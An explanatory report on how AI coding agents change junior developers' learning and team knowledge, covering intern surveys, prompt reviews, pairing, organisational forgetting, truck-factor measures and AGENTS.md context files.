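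Junior developers in many organisations also teach senior colleagues how to use AI assistants well, according to *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices* (2025). This is more an assertion than a finding, but it is plausible. One of the seniors in Feng, Yun and Wang's study thought that some experienced engineers directed AI less well than juniors who had grown up with it. Learning from Oskar would give Gwen a new reason to sit down with him. While he shows her how to set up the agent for the second bank, she might mention the early refund.

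### Did Infobip's interns learn less?

Infobip, a communications software company, has run an engineering internship since 2022, with 225 interns in eight cohorts. Tereza Jurić, an engineer who helps run it, told LeadDev that Shen and Tamkin's quiz results prompted the company to survey its former interns. The results come from 96 of them, who rated their current skills and, from memory, their skills at the start of the internship.

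| Skill | Average growth, interns up to summer 2023 | Average growth, interns from winter 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical skills | 2.50 | 1.56 |
| Teamwork | 2.51 | 1.69 |
| Problem-solving | 2.21 | 1.52 |
| Personal excellence | 2.67 | 1.85 |

The difference between individual cohorts was even larger. Interns from winter 2023 reported technical growth of 2.89 points, and none used AI heavily. Those from summer 2025 reported growth of 0.69 points, and 54% used AI heavily. Satisfaction with the programme rose over the same years. Jurić concluded that interns learn by struggling with a problem, and that AI had removed that struggle.

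She may be right, but the survey has a serious weakness. If it measures growth from the start of the internship to the present, as the description suggests, then someone who interned in winter 2023 has had about two and a half more years of study or work in which to grow than someone who interned in summer 2025. We would expect the earlier intern to report more progress even without AI. The fall was also similar in all four skills, between 31 and 38%, which looks more like the effect of time than of a tool that people use mainly for code.

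The interns also judged themselves, and people remember their younger selves unreliably. The results cover fewer than half of the 225. The company may have selected different kinds of people over the years, or later interns may have arrived knowing more, which would leave them less room to grow. The "pre-AI" group also includes people who interned in summer 2023, more than six months after ChatGPT was released. Infobip could fix much of this by testing each new cohort on the same task at the start and end of the internship, without AI.

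The survey is also poor evidence that mentoring has declined, because interns' ratings of their mentors stayed at about 7.6 out of 10 throughout. Either the mentors were as helpful as ever and something else slowed the interns down, or the interns needed their mentors less and so had no complaints, since an intern can give an excellent score to a mentor they consulted only twice in a summer.

Jurić describes two interns in the winter 2026 cohort who both used AI every day and turned to it first when they got stuck. One asked follow-up questions, could explain all the code, and reported the most growth in the cohort. The other accepted the output with little review and reported no growth. Two people prove very little, and the first may simply have been more curious. But their mentors could have seen the difference by asking each to explain a piece of code, whereas a satisfaction survey could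 not have shown it.

### Reviewing the prompts together with the code

Farid can't tell from a finished pull request how Oskar got there. Oskar might have understood the whole change or none of it, since the agent would have written the same code. Feng, Yun and Wang therefore propose prompt and code reviews. Along with the code, a junior would submit:

1. a description of the problem and what she expected to happen;
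2. the two or three prompts that shaped the solution;
3. a short explanation of why she chose this approach, in her own words.

The idea came out of the last phase of their study. Five seniors each reviewed two juniors' work, spending 12 minutes per junior on the code, a written summary of the fault and the full prompt history. One saw a junior send prompt after prompt without reading the answers and called it a "prompting spiral". Another guessed from a basic question about one function that the junior felt overwhelmed by the program. Others noticed that some juniors never used ordinary tools such as a debugger or a text search.

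Suppose Oskar had attached his prompts to the deployment fix. The first contains the error message, and the second asks the agent to raise the time limit. Farid would see that Oskar never asked what the ninety-second pause was for, and could send Oskar to Gwen, as he did one afternoon before the team had agents. Farid can't tell this from the finished code, because the agent didn't change the pause.

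The seniors disagreed about whether to make a habit of reviewing juniors' prompts. One compared it to questioning people about what they had looked up on Stack Overflow. He would have preferred to know how long a junior spent reading each answer before accepting it. Two others thought prompts were useful but would rather pair with the junior. Nobody checked the seniors' guesses against what the juniors had been thinking, so some may have been wrong. For example, a terse technical prompt might come from an expert or from somebody who copied it from a colleague.

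Feng, Yun and Wang know that reviewers are short of time and that juniors might not want a senior to read their false starts. They suggest letting juniors choose which prompts to show. This addresses both problems but weakens the method, because an embarrassed junior will leave out the false starts. The written explanation has a similar weakness, because an agent could write a good one. Farid would learn more from asking Oskar to explain the change aloud for two minutes. Nobody has yet tried the practice on a working team to see whether juniors learn from it.

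In *Rebuilding the Engineering Growth Ladder for an AI-First World*, a blog post for the consultancy BCG, Paca also recommends reviewing prompts the way teams review code. He suggests short team meetings about what worked with AI and what didn't, which would let the other engineers hear about a junior's mistake too. He reports no results either.

### Pairing on purpose

Teams can arrange for engineers to meet when their work no longer brings them together. Fiona Fung, who leads engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code and Cowork products, said work on the Claude Code team could become "a lonely experience" because everyone was spending so much time with their agents. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic engineering head says Claude Code made employees’ work a ‘lonely experience’* that the company introduced hackathons and pair programming lunches, where employees show each other how they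 use Claude Code. Fung considers both a success and says she learns something every time she watches somebody work.

One of the teams with the best access to agents found it was missing this. But the only evidence that the lunches help is one manager's opinion, and she described the problem as loneliness, which a lunch can relieve without teaching anyone about the system. A company spokesperson told Rogelberg that engineers used to pair to solve a hard problem together and now increasingly pair to see how a colleague uses the tools. Learning how a colleague uses the tools is different from learning how the system works, so Oskar could pick up excellent prompting habits over lunch and still not know why the payments script pauses.

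Oskar would learn more about the system if he and Gwen worked on a real task together. Suppose they spend an hour with the agent on the second bank. The agent writes the code, and Gwen says what worries her about it. She stops at a line that retries a failed payment and asks Oskar what would happen if the first attempt had actually gone through. She might never have thought to write that question down, but she would almost certainly ask it on seeing the line. Oskar can also ask why she skipped the two hundred lines before it.

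Pairing takes a lot of time, which is one reason many teams rarely did it even before AI. Welter and colleagues cite an analysis of 15 studies in which pairs finished sooner and produced better software than individuals but used more working hours. The benefits were smaller for experienced programmers. If an AI agent now does most of the typing, the second person is even harder to justify by the amount of code produced, so a manager who wants pairing will have to count the teaching as part of the work.

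Infobip has changed its internship along similar lines. Interns now try a problem themselves before they ask an AI, and occasionally solve one without it so that they and their mentors can see what they can do on their own. The company asks mentors to follow how an intern works instead of only checking the result. This takes more of a mentor's time than answering questions did, and the company hasn't yet reported whether it helps.

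An hour of pairing a week would take about 90 hours of Gwen's and Oskar's time over a year, or roughly two and a half weeks of one engineer's work. In return, the payments team might have a second person who could look after the bank connection if Gwen left.

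## Forgetting and departures: how knowledge loss is measured

When an engineer leaves, their manager wants to know how much knowledge the team has lost and which parts of the system nobody can now maintain. Researchers have tried to answer these questions using factory output and commit histories, because both are much easier to collect than evidence of what people know. Both methods treat making something as a sign of understanding it, which may be less reliable when AI writes the code.

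### Experience that wears off

Organisational forgetting is a decline in what an organisation can do as its past experience loses its effect. It can happen even if no individual forgets anything, for example when experienced workers leave and their replacements start without that experience. Economists have mostly studied it in factories, where workers usually take fewer hours to build each unit as they build more units.

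In the older model of this learning, a factory's experience is the number of units it has ever made, so it can never fall. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, let experience wear off:

experience this month = r × experience last month + units made last month

Here r is the share of experience that the factory retains from one month to the next. If r is 1, the model is the same as the older one. If r is less than 1, the factory has to keep producing just to stay as good. Argote and her co-authors applied the model to the American shipyards that built Liberty ships, a type of cargo vessel, during the Second World War. They concluded that knowledge gained through production "depreciates rapidly".

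Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* applied the same model to the L-1011 TriStar airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and output varied between 4 and 42 planes a year, which makes forgetting easier to detect than steady production would. By the 112th plane, each took about a sixth as many hours of work as the first. The hours then rose again, even though Lockheed had built more planes by that point. Benkard's main estimate of r was 0.96 a month, so 61% of the factory's experience would remain after a year without production.

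Suppose a factory has experience worth 100 planes and builds two planes a month. After one month its experience is 0.96 × 100 + 2, or 98. After a year it is about 81, even though the factory has built 24 more planes. Under the older model, it would be 124. Benkard also estimated that doubling experience cuts the hours per plane by 35–40%, so a fall from 100 to 81 would add roughly 15% to the hours. The factory would have to build four planes a month to stay at 100.

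Lockheed's union contract may be part of the explanation. When a better job opened, the company had to fill it from inside if it could, which left another job to fill. During layoffs, senior workers could take junior workers' jobs. A single opening could move as many as ten people, each of whom had to learn new work. So a factory could lose experience even when its workers stayed, much as the payments team would if Gwen moved to the fraud department.

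### How much of it was forgetting?

Later researchers have found much less forgetting in both industries. Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, went back to the original records in the National Archives and allowed for changes in what the yards were building. The new rates of forgetting were far lower and "may well be zero". The monthly figures for ships in this table are second-hand, from a passage by Hidalgo that kingcnut, in *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, quotes:

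| Estimate | Experience lost per month | Left after a year without production |
|---|---|---|
| Liberty ships, 1990 | 15–25% | 3–14% |
| Liberty ships, 2007 | 3–6% | 48–69% |
| Lockheed L-1011 | 4% | 61% |

The Lockheed result has critics too. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, the economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski compared Lockheed's production with that of the MD-80, a McDonnell Douglas airliner for which Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on cost analysis. At both companies, costs rose slightly around a strike and soon returned to normal. Supervisors and managers had kept the line going during the strikes, so the companies had kept much of their knowledge. When the three economists allowed for strikes and parts shortages, forgetting explained much less of the rise in Lockheed's hours. They had no direct data on Lockheed's shortages and used a substitute,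 so they haven't ruled out forgetting there.

A software manager would have the same difficulty explaining why a team slowed down a year after adopting agents. Its members may understand the system less well, but the code may also have become messier or the requests harder, and the manager can't tell which from speed alone.

The formula assumes that every unit a factory makes adds the same amount of experience, but it is still useful for thinking about AI because that assumption can be changed. Suppose a software team makes ten changes a month and retains 96% of its experience each month. Its experience will settle at 250, where the monthly loss equals the monthly gain. If agents then double the output to 20 changes, but each change teaches the team only a fifth as much as before, the monthly gain falls from ten to four. Experience will eventually settle at 100, but it will still be about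 192 after one year and 135 after three. Throughout the first year, the team would have twice the output and most of its old knowledge, and would probably consider the agents a success.

All of those numbers are invented except the retention rate, which comes from an aircraft factory. Assembling a fuselage is a skill that improves with repetition, whereas Gwen needed to hear about the double charges only once. One person may remember that kind of fact for decades, and the team may then lose it on the day she leaves.

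### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in some American nuclear warheads. The government stopped making it after the Cold War and dismantled the plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one of them, which required more Fogbank. *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that the agency had "lost knowledge of how to manufacture the material". It had kept few records of the process in the 1980s, and almost all of the expert staff had retired or left.

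NNSA recognised the risk and had a sensible plan to build a new plant early, practise in a surviving pilot plant, and develop a substitute for Fogbank in case production failed. But the new plant opened about a year late, and the agency did less work in the pilot plant than planned. It also dropped the substitute at first, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. The navy preferred Fogbank because the old nuclear tests had proved it. In March 2007 the agency found problems with the final batches, and the first refurbished warhead was ready a year late, in September 2008.

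GAO put the extra cost at $69 million: $22 million for solving the production problems, $23 million for the substitute after all, and $24 million for keeping an assembly plant ready while it waited. GAO mainly blamed poor management of a known risk, and noted that the new plant's late opening matched the programme's delay almost exactly. The $69 million is therefore a poor estimate of what the lost knowledge was worth, because the agency might have relearned the process for much less if it had started earlier.

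TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret Nobody Can* describes one of the technical problems, based on an account in a journal of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Staff had reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records, and their Fogbank came out purer than the original. But the warheads depended on an impurity in the old material, so staff had to change the process to put it back. The original workers may never have known that the impurity mattered, since their process always produced it. The builders of the TEA laser had a similar problem with a transformer.

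NNSA denied having forgotten anything. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), the agency attributed the trouble to the ordinary difficulty of starting a complex new plant, though it conceded that the departure of experienced staff "further complicated" the work. NNSA had an obvious reason to defend itself, but the two accounts can be reconciled, because it may well have kept the recipe and found that it wasn't enough to make FOGBANK.

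### Counting the people a project can't lose

Software teams would like to know about such a risk before the experts retire, and the truck factor is the usual measure of it. Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, calculate it from a project's commit history:

1. List the source files in the latest version, leaving out documentation and code that comes from other projects.
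2. Work out which names and email addresses belong to the same developer.
3. Trace who created each file and who has changed it since.
4. Decide which developers count as authors of each file.
5. Remove the developer who is an author of the most files, then the next, and so on until fewer than half of the files have an author left. The truck factor is the number of developers removed.

In the fourth step, "author" means someone who could probably maintain the file. Each developer gets a degree-of-authorship score for each file:

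DOA = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if not. DL is the number of changes she has made to it, AC is the number other people have made, and ln is the natural logarithm. Creating a file adds nearly as much to her score as seven later changes. A developer is an author if she scores at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file, so a file can have several authors.

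Suppose the payments service has 100 files with one author each. Gwen wrote 45, Farid 25, Lena 20, and the rest of the team 10 in total. If Gwen leaves, 55 files still have an author. If Farid leaves too, only 30 do, which is fewer than half, so the truck factor is two. The truck factor for the bank connection alone is one, but the figure for the whole service doesn't show this.

Avelino and his co-authors calculated the truck factor of 133 popular GitHub projects. It was one for 34% of them and two for another 31%, so about two-thirds of these projects apparently depended on one or two people. Linux had the highest truck factor, at 57.

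The researchers then asked the projects' developers about these results and analysed answers from 62 projects. Where the answer was clear, 84% agreed at least partly that the method had found the main developers, but only 53% agreed at least partly that losing them would cause trouble. Many of those who disagreed said that somebody else could take over. Others complained that the method gave too much credit to people who had created the files years ago and moved on. The method also treats all files as equally important, although a team may never again need the author of a file that nobody changes.

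Three of the projects had a truck factor of one and had already lost that person. PocketHub, an app for using GitHub on a phone, was almost inactive. At Metrics, a tool for monitoring software, some problems went unresolved for a long time before another developer offered to take over. Homebrew Cask, which installs Mac applications, was "not in trouble", and a developer there credited thorough documentation and colleagues ready to teach newcomers. The truck factor correctly showed that each project depended on one person, but it couldn't predict how well each would cope with the loss.

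In *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss* (2016), Rigby and colleagues used authorship records to estimate how much knowledge an organisation loses when its developers leave. Martin Robillard studied the same problem in *Turnover-induced knowledge loss in practice* (2021). A measure based on authorship will count everything Gwen committed as lost when she leaves, including code that Farid has reviewed for years and could easily maintain. It will also miss anything she knew that never led to a commit, such as whom to call at the bank.

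### A score for how well someone knows a file

AI creates a new problem for these measures, because a developer can now add hundreds of lines without writing any of them. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, tried to estimate how much this matters. They used a newer score called the Degree of Expertise, which counts the lines a developer has added instead of the number of changes:

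DOE = 5.28223 + 0.23173 × ln(1 + lines added) + 0.36151 × creator − 0.28761 × ln(lines in the file) − 0.19421 × ln(1 + days since last commit)

"Creator" is 1 for the person who created the file and 0 for everyone else. Because of the logarithms, the first few lines a developer adds raise her score much more than the same number added later, and her first few days away lower it more than later days do.

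Suppose Oskar asks an agent for a new refunds file. The file grows to 800 lines, 500 of them committed under his name, and his last commit was 30 days ago. His score is 5.28 + 1.44 + 0.36 − 1.92 − 0.67, or 4.49. It would be the same if he had written every line himself. If we credit some of his lines to the AI, the score changes like this:

| Lines credited to the AI | Lines left to Oskar | Oskar's score |
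|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | 4.49 |
| 39% | 305 | 4.38 |
| All | 0 | 3.05 |

Removing 39% of the lines lowers the score by about as much as another 25 days without a commit. Even with no lines left, Oskar scores 3.05, because he still counts as the file's creator and as someone who worked on it recently.

Cury and Avelino searched GitHub for source files in which a developer had left a link to a ChatGPT conversation. They compared the code in each conversation with the lines the developer added along with the link, and counted only exact matches as copied. The average share of copied code was 39%, and the median was 31%.

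They then simulated the effect on 24 well-known projects. For each developer, they picked 10% of the files at random, removed 39% of the lines that person had added to them, and recalculated the project's truck factor. They repeated this with 20, 30, 40 and 50% of the files, which gave 120 results. The truck factor fell in 86 of them, by a median of two developers, and rose in one. For example, the truck factor of Microsoft's code editor VS Code fell from 18 to 16 when half of the files were affected.

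The individual scores had fallen by only about 0.13 on average, but even a small drop can change the truck factor because a person whose score falls below the threshold no longer counts as an expert on that file.

The simulation shows how the number would change if developers learned less from copied code, which Cury and Avelino assumed but didn't test. In support, they cite research in which people learned more by retyping a solution, though retyping didn't help in Shen and Tamkin's trial. The assumption is still plausible, since the experiments on AI and code comprehension mostly point the same way. But the 86 falls come from the simulation, not from observing projects become more fragile.

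The 39% figure is probably out of date as well. Cury and Avelino searched in November 2024 and found mostly tiny projects, typically with one contributor, whose owners had chosen to disclose their use of ChatGPT. A coding agent in late 2026 may write nearly all of a change. Subtracting all of the agent's lines would lower the scores much further, but it would also assume that an engineer who had studied every line had learned nothing.

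The absolute numbers need even more caution. The web framework Rails had a truck factor of nine in the 2016 study and 455 in the newer one, while the figure for Linux went from 57 to 604. Both projects had changed between the studies, and the earlier study left out Linux's device drivers. But the newer study also used a different expertise score, and it is hard to believe that Rails could now lose 454 developers without serious trouble. A company would do better to apply one method to the same project every year and watch for changes, as long as authorship means the same thing each year.

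### Does a commit still show what anyone knows?

Wheeler (2026), in *The Substrate Collapse*, argues that it doesn't. Wheeler is an independent researcher who thinks AI has made the truck factor and all related measures invalid, so that no correction like Cury and Avelino's could save them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. All of these measures infer that people understand the code they have authored.
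2. This used to be a fair guess, because somebody usually had to write the code, and writing it usually forced her to build what Naur called a theory of the program.
3. A person can now merge an agent's code after studying it, skimming it or not reading it at all, and the commit looks the same in each case.
4. So the authorship record no longer contains any information about who understands the code, and no way of weighting it can put that information back.

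The third step is clearly right, because Oskar scores 4.49 for a file he has never read. Wheeler claims only that we can't tell from authorship whether people understand AI-written code poorly, not that they always do.

The fourth step doesn't follow from the third. A person who is 180 centimetres tall may weigh 60 kilograms or 120, but height still helps predict weight. Likewise, a commit can be some evidence of understanding, even though its author may understand the code well or not at all. This was already true before AI, as Wheeler acknowledges. An engineer who spent two days directing an agent through the refund code, rejecting some of its ideas and testing others, will usually know more about refunds than a colleague who spent those days on gift cards.

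So the correlation has probably weakened, but showing that it has vanished would require measuring both authorship and understanding on the same AI-written systems. Wheeler has no such data, but points to signs that other measures of software work are becoming less reliable. For example, a large industry report found a steep rise in how much recent code developers deleted, but its data didn't show whether they were cleaning up or redoing bad work. Wheeler says these signs support the argument but don't prove it. The remaining correlation may also vary widely between teams. It could be close to zero on a team that merges agents' changes unread, and quite high on one where engineers have to explain a change before merging it.

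Wheeler also rejects weighting commits by how carefully people reviewed them, arguing that this only rearranges the same authorship record. But review data contains information that authorship data lacks. Suppose Farid asks in a review what happens if a refund arrives before its payment, and the question exposes a fault. He has shown that he understands something about refunds, although he wrote none of the code. Time spent reading a change is weaker evidence, and approval within ten seconds is fairly good evidence that nobody read it. A company could test fifty engineers on files they had merged, only reviewed, or never opened, and check which records predicted their scores. The results might not stay valid, though, because engineers can also ask an agent to write their review comments.

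To make the argument testable, Wheeler predicts how teams will handle unfamiliar failures in systems built largely by AI. Wheeler expects teams that score badly on a direct measure of comprehension to take longer to fix the problem, pass it on to someone else more often, and get the first repair wrong more often, even when the system has a healthy truck factor. On this view, the comprehension measure will predict these outcomes but the truck factor won't, and Wheeler accepts that the argument is wrong if the truck factor still predicts them as well as it did before AI.

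According to Wheeler, nobody can run this experiment yet because there is no way to measure comprehension across a whole team. But researchers could test half of the prediction now by checking whether the truck factor has become worse at predicting how incidents go since companies adopted agents. They would need only commit histories and incident records from before and after adoption.

Researchers might find that the truck factor never predicted incidents well. Avelino and his co-authors checked their results against developers' opinions and didn't look at incidents. If the truck factor was a poor predictor in 2019, researchers couldn't attribute its failure in 2026 to AI. They would also have to allow for the agents that now help repair the systems, since a fast repair may no longer mean that anyone on the team understood the fault.

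### Testing what people understand

The alternative is to ask people to show what they know. Wheeler lists four things that somebody who understands a system can do, and each is easy to turn into a question for the payments team:

- She can predict what the system will do in a case she hasn't seen. What happens if a customer cancels an order while the bank is processing the payment?
- She can find where to make a change. Which files would the team have to edit to accept a second currency?
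- She can tell essential behaviour from accidental behaviour. Does anything depend on the order in which the service sends out refunds?
- She can reconstruct the reason for a decision. Why does the deployment script pause for ninety seconds?

Researchers have measured comprehension in several ways. Wheeler cites studies that used brain scans, records of how people read code, and observation of professionals at work. Shen and Tamkin gave their participants quizzes, as did Balepur and colleagues. All of these methods measure how well one person understands a limited piece of code or a single tool, but a manager needs to know how well six people, between them, understand a system of several hundred thousand lines that changes every day.

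Sampling is the natural way to test knowledge of a system that large, but small samples are very imprecise. If an engineer correctly answers 12 of 20 randomly chosen questions, her true level could easily be 20 percentage points above or below 60%. A team that gave such a test every quarter would notice a collapse but miss a gradual decline, which is more likely. Asking more questions would help but take more of everyone's time.

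Predictions are easier to score than reasons. Anyone can check a prediction by running the program, but checking a reason requires someone who knows it or a written record of it, and code that an agent wrote last month may have neither. The questions that are easiest to score may also be the least revealing, since predictions were the only type on which Balepur's agent users didn't do clearly worse.

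People can also prepare for a test without learning much, and engineers would have a strong reason to if the results affected their pay. Wheeler therefore expects any such test to give only a rough estimate, but would still prefer it to a precise count of something else. That seems right for decisions such as whether Gwen can take three months' leave. For following hundreds of projects over ten years, a commit-based measure may remain the only practical one, and even a weak correlation with what engineers know would be useful if somebody checked it against a few direct tests.

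An average of individual scores also doesn't show how much of the system the team understands together. Six engineers who all understand the same half would have the same average as six who each understand half but together cover all of it. To measure the team's coverage, the payments team could apply the last step of Avelino's method to explanations instead of commits. The team would choose the ten parts of the service that could do the most damage, and each engineer would privately explain what each part does in one awkward case. At five minutes an answer, this would take the six engineers five hours in total. Somebody would then mark the parts that only one person could explain and those that no one could. Gwen's bank connection would be in the first group and refunds in the second, although the commit history lists five people who have worked on refunds since January.

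## Whether AI systems and written records can hold the knowledge instead

Nobody on the payments team can explain the refund code any more, but a coding agent can. Within minutes, it can read every file, describe what happens to a refund between the customer's request and the bank, and show where the check against paying twice now runs, which Lena couldn't do. It can also search ten years of tickets and chat messages for a newcomer, which no colleague would do, and it remains available after colleagues retire. On this view, the team has lost very little, because its knowledge has moved to where everyone can reach it.

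Depending on an agent would still count as knowledge erosion, because the team would need outside help. That isn't necessarily a problem, since teams also depend on electricity suppliers. It becomes a problem if little of the team's knowledge reaches the agent or if the agent is unavailable when something breaks.

An agent doesn't automatically remember earlier sessions, so teams write notes for it in a context file, often named AGENTS.md, in the repository. The agent loads this file before starting work. The file usually describes the project, lists its build and test commands, and sets out the team's conventions. Some agents also record what they learn in memory files. If the payments team had put a note in its context file to leave the ninety-second pause alone because the bank might otherwise charge customers twice, Oskar's agent would have loaded that warning. As with Xerox's Eureka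 database, though, somebody has to supply the warning first.

### Meta's fifty unwritten patterns

Meta (2026) describes on its engineering blog how it tried to write such notes for a large private data pipeline with more than 4,100 files in three programming languages. Adding one data field requires matching changes in six places. Agents working on the pipeline explored the code and guessed repeatedly, and often produced code that ran but was subtly wrong. They had no way to find out, for example, that dozens of values labelled "deprecated" must stay in the code for compatibility with stored data.

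Meta's engineers ran more than 50 specialised agents in stages. Two mapped the code. Eleven then read every file and answered the same five questions about each module, including which hidden patterns make a build fail and what undocumented knowledge the comments contain. Other agents turned the answers into 59 context files of 25 to 35 lines each, then critiqued them over three rounds and corrected them. The files included more than 50 patterns that, according to Meta, nobody had written down before. On six test tasks, agents that had the files made about 40% fewer tool calls, such as opening a file or running a search.

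The people reporting these results built the system, and six tasks is a very small test. Fewer tool calls mean less searching, but they don't show that more of the changes were correct. Other AI agents gave the quality scores, which rose from 3.65 to 4.20 out of 5. One figure also looks like a mistake. Meta says all 59 files together take up less than 0.1% of what a modern model can read at once, but at about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) per file, that would require a model that could read at least 59 million tokens.

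Meta's agents found the knowledge in these files by reading code and comments, so it must have left some trace there, although Meta presents it as having existed only in engineers' heads. Making such knowledge easy to find is still useful, and many teams have plenty of it. But the same method would miss the reason for Gwen's pause, because it isn't in any file.

Meta also reports that getting guidance on complicated changes used to take about two days of research and conversations with engineers, and now takes about 30 minutes. Some of those conversations therefore no longer happen, and Meta didn't report what the engineers used to learn from them.

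The notes also have to be kept accurate. Meta warns that out-of-date context does more harm than none, and it runs automatic jobs every few weeks to check file paths, look for gaps and repair references. Those jobs suit facts about the code, but some notes depend on facts outside it. If the bank fixed its gateway years ago, a line telling agents never to remove the pause would be wrong but could still pass every check of the files.

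### Do the files make agents better?

Controlled tests of context files have been disappointing. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) measured how often four coding agents' changes passed the tests on 300 tasks from popular Python projects and 138 from twelve less-known ones. Files written by AI made no significant difference to success on either set and raised costs by 20% or more. Only the less-known projects had files written by their own developers. Success was 2.4% higher on average with those files than with none, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.21). But agents did significantly better with the developers' files than with the AI-written ones (p = 0.038), so the developers may have recorded something useful that the AI had missed.

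Meta argues, in response to research of this kind, that models already know famous projects such as Django from their training, so notes about them are redundant. This objection is fair for the tests on popular projects but weaker for the twelve smaller ones, where the files didn't clearly help either. Even those were public, though, and a company's private code may be harder still.

The tests could also have missed a useful effect. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of current practice, statistical tests could rule out only an effect on correctness larger than about 10 to 15 percentage points. The review describes narrow rules that prevent a particular failure as the most plausible use for such files, because agents do follow the instructions in them. A warning about the pause would be such a rule, but its benefit wouldn't appear in a benchmark like this one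 because none of the payments team's tests cover the double charges. If agents follow instructions reliably, they will also follow outdated ones.

### Can an agent be a member of the team's memory?

A notebook can store knowledge without belonging to a group's transactive memory as a colleague does. Hopf, Nahr and colleagues (2025) argue in *The group mind of hybrid teams with humans and intelligent agents* that an AI agent can belong. They studied two digital health coaches, one for children with asthma and one for adults who wanted to change a personality trait. People treated the coach as a member when it could handle a complicated task at least as well as a person, and as a place to look things up when it couldn't. The asthma coach took part in 99.5% of patients' 15,152 conversational turns, and health professionals handled the rest. Much of the testimony comes from researchers who worked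 on the coaches, and coaching is very different from software development. Rubin (2025), in *Teamwork makes the dream work*, considers it an open question whether teams of people and AI can develop a transactive memory at all.

AI systems and written records may be able to do some of the things a team member does and not others. Members specialise, for example. The health coaches' software could do this, because it could tell one sleeper's cough from another's, which nobody else on the care team was doing. A general coding agent can read the refund code and the bank connection equally well, which makes it useful everywhere but gives the engineers less reason to divide the subjects among themselves.

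Team members also keep track of what the others know. For *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026) interviewed 14 people who regularly used AI for office work or programming. The participants knew well which tasks to give the AI, and often went to it before any colleague, but it kept no lasting record of what they knew. One said that every new chat was "always like a restart". A memory file can now carry over a list of who knows what, so this is no longer a firm limit. The list would still need upkeep, and in September it would have listed Lena as the expert on refunds.

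A useful directory entry for the agent would list the specific subjects it is good for. On the payments team, engineers should ask the agent what the refund code does today and Gwen what the bank tends to do. A directory that listed the agent under every subject would be too general to be much help.

People also need to trust each team member about the right things. Meske and colleagues' interviewees credited the AI with expertise but checked its answers, whereas some trusted a human colleague without checking. The researchers suggest adding "trust markers" to a directory that includes AI, to note which sources to verify. Such a note about Lena would have helped Oskar. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of intensive-care teams in which an AI diagnostic agent helped teams suggest new explanations and speak up, but only if they were already performing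 well. McWilliams and Randolph's survey in *Transactive memory systems in superteams* (2024) similarly linked a stronger transactive memory to more trust in an AI assistant. If that pattern holds for engineers, agents may be most useful to teams that already work well and need the least help.

There is also a dispute about whether trust in an AI is the same as trust in a person. Annunziata and colleagues left credibility out of their survey of software teams because they regard it as a judgement that people make about human teammates. The distinction matters in practice because a human teammate like Gwen can say that she isn't sure, and she has a reputation to lose if she is wrong.

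Finally, a member takes in new knowledge, as Gwen does when Farid forwards her the bank's emails. Most of the people Meske and colleagues interviewed found AI passive by comparison, because it did only what they asked with what they gave it. But Hopf's coaches sent reminders and asked relatives to record videos for the professionals to assess, because their designers had built those routines. The payments team could likewise have an agent read the bank's emails, note any dates in a memory file and open a ticket. The agent would still miss what the bank's engineer told Gwen on the phone unless she passed it on.

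An AI agent can already do much of what a team member does when the subject is the code itself, but adding one may also change what the other members know. Meske and colleagues cite experiments by Fügener and others in which AI advice made people more accurate but reduced each person's unique knowledge, so that larger groups could do worse. Engineers who all take the same advice have fewer independent opinions to offer each other.

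Designers could use agents to keep people in touch with human experts. Hopf and colleagues mention that the chat tool Slack can find coworkers discussing a similar topic and suggest bringing them in. *Hivemind* (2026) goes further and proposes that each person's agent record decisions, reasons and past failures as they come up, and that the agents exchange these records across the organisation. An engineer on the shipping team could then learn about the slow clock from Farid's session without ever meeting him.

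*Hivemind* concedes that agents would capture only "residues" of tacit knowledge, the parts that surface while somebody is working with an AI. Those might be enough for the clock. But if the design lets knowledge pass between people who never meet, it could remove their reasons to meet. Naming a colleague who has worked on the same problem, as Annunziata and colleagues suggest, would reduce that risk and would take only one extra line.

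### The compiler analogy

Programmers have given up understanding one layer of their programs before, apparently without regret. Some engineers argue from this that they can safely give up another:

1. Compilers took over the writing of machine code, and most programmers stopped being able to read it.
2. This did little harm, because programmers still understood the source code that they gave the compiler.
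3. A coding agent turns plain-language instructions into source code much as a compiler turns source code into machine code.
4. So programmers can stop reading source code too, as long as they understand their own instructions.

The history is broadly right. A few specialists still read machine code, to speed up a program or track down a fault in a compiler, and everyone else relies on them. That works partly because so many people use the same compilers that somebody usually finds a serious fault before it reaches a given team, and there are experts to ask. By contrast, only six people maintain the payments service, and nobody outside the company has ever seen its code.

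The comparison between agents and compilers is weaker. A compiler follows a programming language's specification, which says what each statement must do and rarely changes, so a programmer can predict what the machine code will do without reading it. An instruction such as "remove the values we no longer use" has no such specification. An agent that followed it in Meta's pipeline might delete the "deprecated" values and break the handling of old data. The instruction was clear, but the team intended an exception that nobody had recorded, a problem Storey calls intent debt.

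Programmers who use a compiler save their source code and can discard the machine code, since they can regenerate it from the source. When they use an agent, they usually keep the code it writes, discard the prompts and ask for another change the next week. After a hundred such sessions, the code is the only complete record of what the service does, so the next engineer or agent has to start from it.

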